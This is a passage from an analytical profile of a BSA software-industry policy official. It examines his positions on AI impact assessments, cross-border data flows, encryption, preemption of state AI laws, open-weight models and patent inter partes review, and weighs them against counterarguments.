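The main objection to BSA's approach is that companies would be judging their own products. A company would choose the measure of fairness, decide which risks are acceptable and keep the records, possibly while under pressure to release the product. Cooper did not ask for an outside audit or a duty to publish the assessment or send it to a regulator. Rotenberg's objection in 2018 to letting companies judge the harm from their own breaches applies here too.

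BSA's guide addresses part of this objection. It recommends that separate teams build a system, check compliance and oversee the whole process, and that company leaders be accountable for releasing high-risk products. It also advises companies whose staff lack diversity to consult outsiders, including people the system may affect. But the reviewers may still work for the company that wants to sell or use the system.

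BSA also argued that fixed rules soon become outdated and that no single test of fairness would suit every system. Researchers have identified at least 21 definitions of fairness, and no system can satisfy them all at once. This is a good argument against requiring one test for everything, but a less convincing one against outside review, because an auditor could still examine whether a company had good reasons for the test it chose. In the hospital case, academic researchers discovered the bias after the algorithm was in wide use.

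## Articles and press statements on trade, patents and AI

Outside hearings, Cooper makes BSA's case in short articles on its blog and in comments to reporters, which BSA reposts on its website. Many of the comments are only a sentence or two, so they give his positions but little of his evidence.

### Data as a trade issue

Cooper's early articles, from late 2016 and 2017, were mostly about who can move or read the data that software companies hold. BSA's list includes pieces on encryption, American trade with Vietnam, a court case over emails stored in Ireland, and "cross-border data flows", the movement of information between servers in different countries.

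BSA treats data flows as a trade issue because its members export services over the internet and can't deliver them without moving their customers' data. For example, a furniture maker in Hanoi might use an American payroll service with servers in Singapore, sending its employees' records abroad each month. If Vietnam required such records to stay in the country, the American firm would have to rent servers there or lose the customer, while a local competitor could carry on as before. The rule would protect the local firm much as a tariff would, and governments usually negotiate limits on such barriers in trade agreements.

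Cooper wrote an article on Vietnam after President Trump met Prime Minister Nguyen Xuan Phuc in 2017. He noted the headlines about an estimated $8 billion in deals for jet engines, windmills and construction equipment, then discussed what was "less apparent" in the talks. A few months before the meeting, Trump had withdrawn from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement Vietnam had also signed, which would have limited rules on where companies keep data. In 2018 Vietnam passed a cybersecurity law that required some companies to store users' data in the country.

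Governments have reasons for such rules besides protecting local companies. Some want their privacy laws to keep applying to the data, and others want their police to have access to it. In October 2023 the US trade representative withdrew support for data-flow rules in talks at the World Trade Organization, to leave room for Congress to regulate technology companies. BSA summarized Cooper's February 2024 comments to Bloomberg Law as a call for legislation to focus on strong security and privacy requirements. This is a reasonable answer to worries about privacy, since a badly secured server is unsafe in any country, but it does less for a government that fears another state will order a company to hand over the data.

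The Irish case was about such an order. American prosecutors had a warrant for a customer's emails, which Microsoft kept on a server in Dublin. A panel of the federal appeals court in New York ruled in July 2016 that the warrant did not cover them, and in January 2017 the full court declined to rehear the case. Cooper wrote that the decision had "less to do with the action in court" than with what Congress did next. Congress settled the matter in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires companies to obey such warrants wherever they store the data but lets them object in some cases where this would break another country's law. The Supreme Court then dismissed the Microsoft case as moot.

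In his article on encryption, Cooper praised a House working group for taking on "a seemingly impossible task" and called its findings balanced. The group had studied whether and how police should get access to encrypted messages and devices. Its first finding, in December 2016, was that any measure that weakens encryption works against the national interest. The software industry held the same position, and police and prosecutors may have considered the findings less balanced than Cooper did.

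### A federal law for high-risk AI

By 2024 AI had become one of Cooper's main subjects. He used BSA's blog to introduce its "AI Policy Solutions", a set of recommendations for policymakers. In another article there, he discussed a BSA analysis of how ready nine jurisdictions were to make AI policy and asked whether that year's elections would change their course (BSA).

His requests to Congress were more specific. In remarks that BSA (2024) posted on 19 July, Cooper told the newsletter Inside AI Policy that BSA would "most ideally" want a law requiring companies to manage the risks of high-risk AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a loan or a job. He conceded that Congress "seems more inclined to address discrete AI issues for now." In a statement to Nextgov/FCW, a government technology news site, that BSA (2024) posted on 1 August, he urged Congress to require risk management programs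 and, as in his 2021 testimony, impact assessments. An impact assessment covers one system, while a risk management program sets a company's general procedures and names the people responsible for them.

Cooper argued that this approach was workable, that it fitted an "emerging policy consensus", and that national rules would give companies clarity. The claim of consensus had some basis. Colorado had passed a law in May 2024 that required impact assessments for high-risk AI, and the European Union's AI Act, which also requires risk management for high-risk systems, came into force on the day BSA posted the statement. But Cooper offered no evidence in either comment that assessments reduce harm, and agreement among lawmakers doesn't show that they do.

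### Fifty state laws

A year later Cooper's main concern was state legislation. The House had voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium from a budget bill. Two weeks later, as Congress considered reviving it, Cooper told The Dispatch that a "patchwork of 50 different state laws" would make it much harder for companies to adopt AI and leave them less competitive, according to BSA (2025). He said "we all" wanted a good federal framework that applied across the country.

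Cooper was talking about the companies that use AI, which include most of the customers of the alliance's members. A retailer with shops in 20 states might use one program to screen job applicants in all of them. If one state required a notice to applicants, another an impact assessment and a third an outside audit, the retailer would have to meet all three requirements or use the program in fewer states.

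Cooper had made the same argument about data breaches in 2018, when he could count 52 breach notification standards. He had less evidence for it on AI. The 50 AI laws were a forecast, since most states had no general law on AI and Colorado's had not yet taken effect.

Supporters of state laws answer that the states have protected people where Congress has not. In May 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to reject the moratorium. They said that states had acted against known harms, including AI-generated sexual images, deepfakes meant to mislead voters, and algorithms that landlords use to set rents, and that the moratorium included no federal rules to replace the state ones. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said that Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own laws on privacy and children's online safety. Supporters also argue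 that states can try different rules and Congress can later copy the ones that work.

Cooper's requests of 2024 and 2025 are compatible. He wanted a federal law both times, and a duty to assess high-risk AI could be part of the framework he described to The Dispatch. They would conflict if Congress blocked the state laws and wrote no rules of its own, because no general AI law would then require the assessments he had asked for. The moratorium allowed for that outcome. As lobbyists pointed out, it would not have stopped Congress from regulating AI, but it would have removed much of the pressure to do so. In the remarks BSA reposted, Cooper neither endorsed nor opposed the moratorium.

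Colorado's law is awkward for Cooper because it required the kind of assessment he had urged Congress to adopt, but it would still have been part of the patchwork of state laws he warned about.

### Albright and Espinel

Craig Albright, BSA's senior vice president for US government relations, made its next major statements on preemption. He runs BSA's lobbying of Congress, the administration and the states, while Cooper's team works on policy worldwide. Their roles overlap somewhat, since Cooper has also commented on bills in Congress.

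When Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, Albright welcomed its emphasis on a national approach and instruction to the White House to draft legislation (BSA, 2025). He did not comment on the order's plan to challenge state laws, and said the best way forward was legislation "grounded in areas of consensus". Albright also spoke for BSA on Colorado's law.

In BSA's *Preemption With Precision* (January 2026), Albright proposed that when Congress sets a national approach to a particular AI issue, it should displace state laws on that issue only. His example was the safety of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. California's SB 53 requires their developers to assess risks, publish safety documents and report incidents, and New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Albright suggested that Congress require a safety framework and some disclosure from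 developers whose models pose certain risks. He wrote that Congress could also set voluntary disclosure standards and exempt companies that met them from the states' transparency rules.

Under this proposal, states would lose no authority until Congress acted, which removes the main objection to the moratorium. But "the same issue" is hard to define. Albright said states could keep improving workplace protections, yet a federal law on high-risk AI of the kind Cooper wanted would cover hiring software. A state law on AI in hiring could therefore be treated as either a workplace protection or a regulation of high-risk AI.

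In July 2026 BSA asked the Senate Commerce Committee for a single national AI standard to replace the patchwork, which sounds broader than Albright's rule. BSA's (2026) summary of the letter lists transparency requirements, standards for labelling AI-generated content, and narrow safeguards for frontier models that threaten national security. BSA supported requiring developers of generative AI applications to label content with hidden marks that software can read. The summary does not mention impact assessments. BSA still called for a "risk-based" approach, but its list is closer to the discrete issues Cooper had expected Congress to prefer than to the law he most wanted.

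Victoria Espinel, BSA's chief executive, has spoken for the group on frontier AI. In June 2026 she welcomed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity and supported giving defenders access to powerful new models before attackers get them (BSA, 2026). Cooper's known comments on AI are about ordinary business uses that can harm people unfairly. He doesn't appear to have taken a public position on catastrophic risk.

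In July 2024, Cooper welcomed a report from the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) on open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. In BSA's *NTIA Report Recognizes Role of Open-Source AI* (2024), he said that open models can widen access to AI, increase competition and improve transparency, and he asked for policies based on risk.

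Espinel made this case at greater length in August 2026, in BSA's *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026). She granted that criminals can misuse open models, as they can proprietary ones, and argued that the law should regulate what an organisation does with a model, not the release of its weights. But a developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so rules on use may come too late for the most dangerous ones. On 2 December, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported a new appeal by BSA, which cited lower costs across the economy. The appeal was in the association's name and is not evidence of anything Cooper said.

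### Patents as an AI issue

In his most detailed recent article, *Why Patent Policy Matters for Innovation and Competition* (BSA, February 2026), Cooper wrote that the US Patent and Trademark Office was putting American leadership in AI at risk by making it harder to challenge weak patents through inter partes review (IPR). He had also written about IPR after the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on the nominee to run the office (BSA).

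Cooper's argument starts from the complaints about bad patents and forced settlements that led to the America Invents Act. He added that patent examiners handle hundreds of thousands of applications a year, often in a hurry, and hear only from the applicant. Defeating a bad patent in court costs millions of dollars, he said, and without the cheaper option of inter partes review (IPR), patent owners could "extort an AI company or its customers".

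Cooper wrote that the office agreed to review 70 per cent of the challenges it received in 2024 and 20 per cent in 2025. He said its new policies and proposed rules made IPR "virtually impossible" to use. That is an overstatement, since the office still agreed to review one challenge in five. However, the percentages may understate the change, because filings fell steeply at the end of 2025, according to Law360's *PTAB Filings Crashed After Squires And Stewart's Shake-Ups*. For example, if filings fell from 100 to 50 while the acceptance rate fell from 70 to 20 per cent, the number of reviews would fall from 70 to 10. The percentages also don't show how many of the rejected challenges were good ones.

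In 2018, Cooper argued for letting the covered business method program expire, partly because companies could use IPR instead. The change also weakens that argument. Companies that had used the program now have fewer options when the patent office turns down an IPR.

### The patent office's reasons

The patent office proposed its rules in October 2025. A challenger would have to give up the right to argue in court that the invention was old or obvious. The office would also normally refuse a review if a court or its own board had already upheld the disputed parts of the patent, or if another tribunal was likely to rule first.

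The office's main reason was duplication. The Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), which campaigns for stronger patent rights, collected the office's figures in *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026). In more than 80 per cent of IPRs, the challenger was also disputing the patent's validity in court. About 54 per cent of petitions were among several against the same patent, and 35 per cent followed an earlier petition against it. A patent owner who wins one review may face another from a different company, because the ban on repeating arguments binds only the losing challenger and its close associates. The office also argued that weak patent rights help large companies copy small ones, which can concentrate a market.

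C4IP quotes a 2008 Senate report in which several senators warned of this problem. The senators, including Jon Kyl, who later worked with Cooper at Covington, said a large manufacturer could force small patent holders into reviews until "they run out of money". Cooper wrote that IPR affects only patents that the office should not have issued. That may be true of the final rulings, but the owner of a valid patent still has to pay to defend it.

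The figures on duplication don't prove abuse, though, because companies usually file a petition after being sued, so most reviews will overlap with a lawsuit. When an owner sues ten companies over one patent, several may challenge it for their own reasons. A rule against repeat petitions by the same company would address harassment more directly than a rule that makes every challenger give up arguments in court.

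Laura Peter, a former deputy director of the patent office, reached the opposite conclusion from Cooper about AI. She argued in Fortune that investors need to know a patent will "withstand challenge" before they pay for AI in factories, power grids or hospitals. In *Former Trump official*, Peter (2026) mainly wanted Congress to clarify which software inventions qualify for a patent, and did not discuss IPR. Cooper was describing companies sued over bad patents, while Peter was describing companies trying to raise money on good ones. Neither named an AI company that had suffered either problem, so the link each drew between patent policy and American leadership in AI is plausible but unproven.

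The Innovation Alliance, a patent owners' group, urged the administration to adopt the rules in mid-October 2026, when they were still not final a year after the office proposed them (McDermott, 2026, in *Innovation Alliance Pushes for Trump Admin to Finalize Proposed PTAB Changes*). A White House agency was reviewing the rules and had held dozens of meetings with supporters and opponents, according to Law360's *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands*.

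In the autumn of 2025 the office's director, John Squires, took personal control of decisions to open reviews. From 16 November 2026 he again let panels of the board's judges decide whether a challenge was strong enough for a review, as Quinn (2026) reported in *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges*. This meets only part of Cooper's complaint, because the proposed rules would still stop many challenges before anyone considered their strength.
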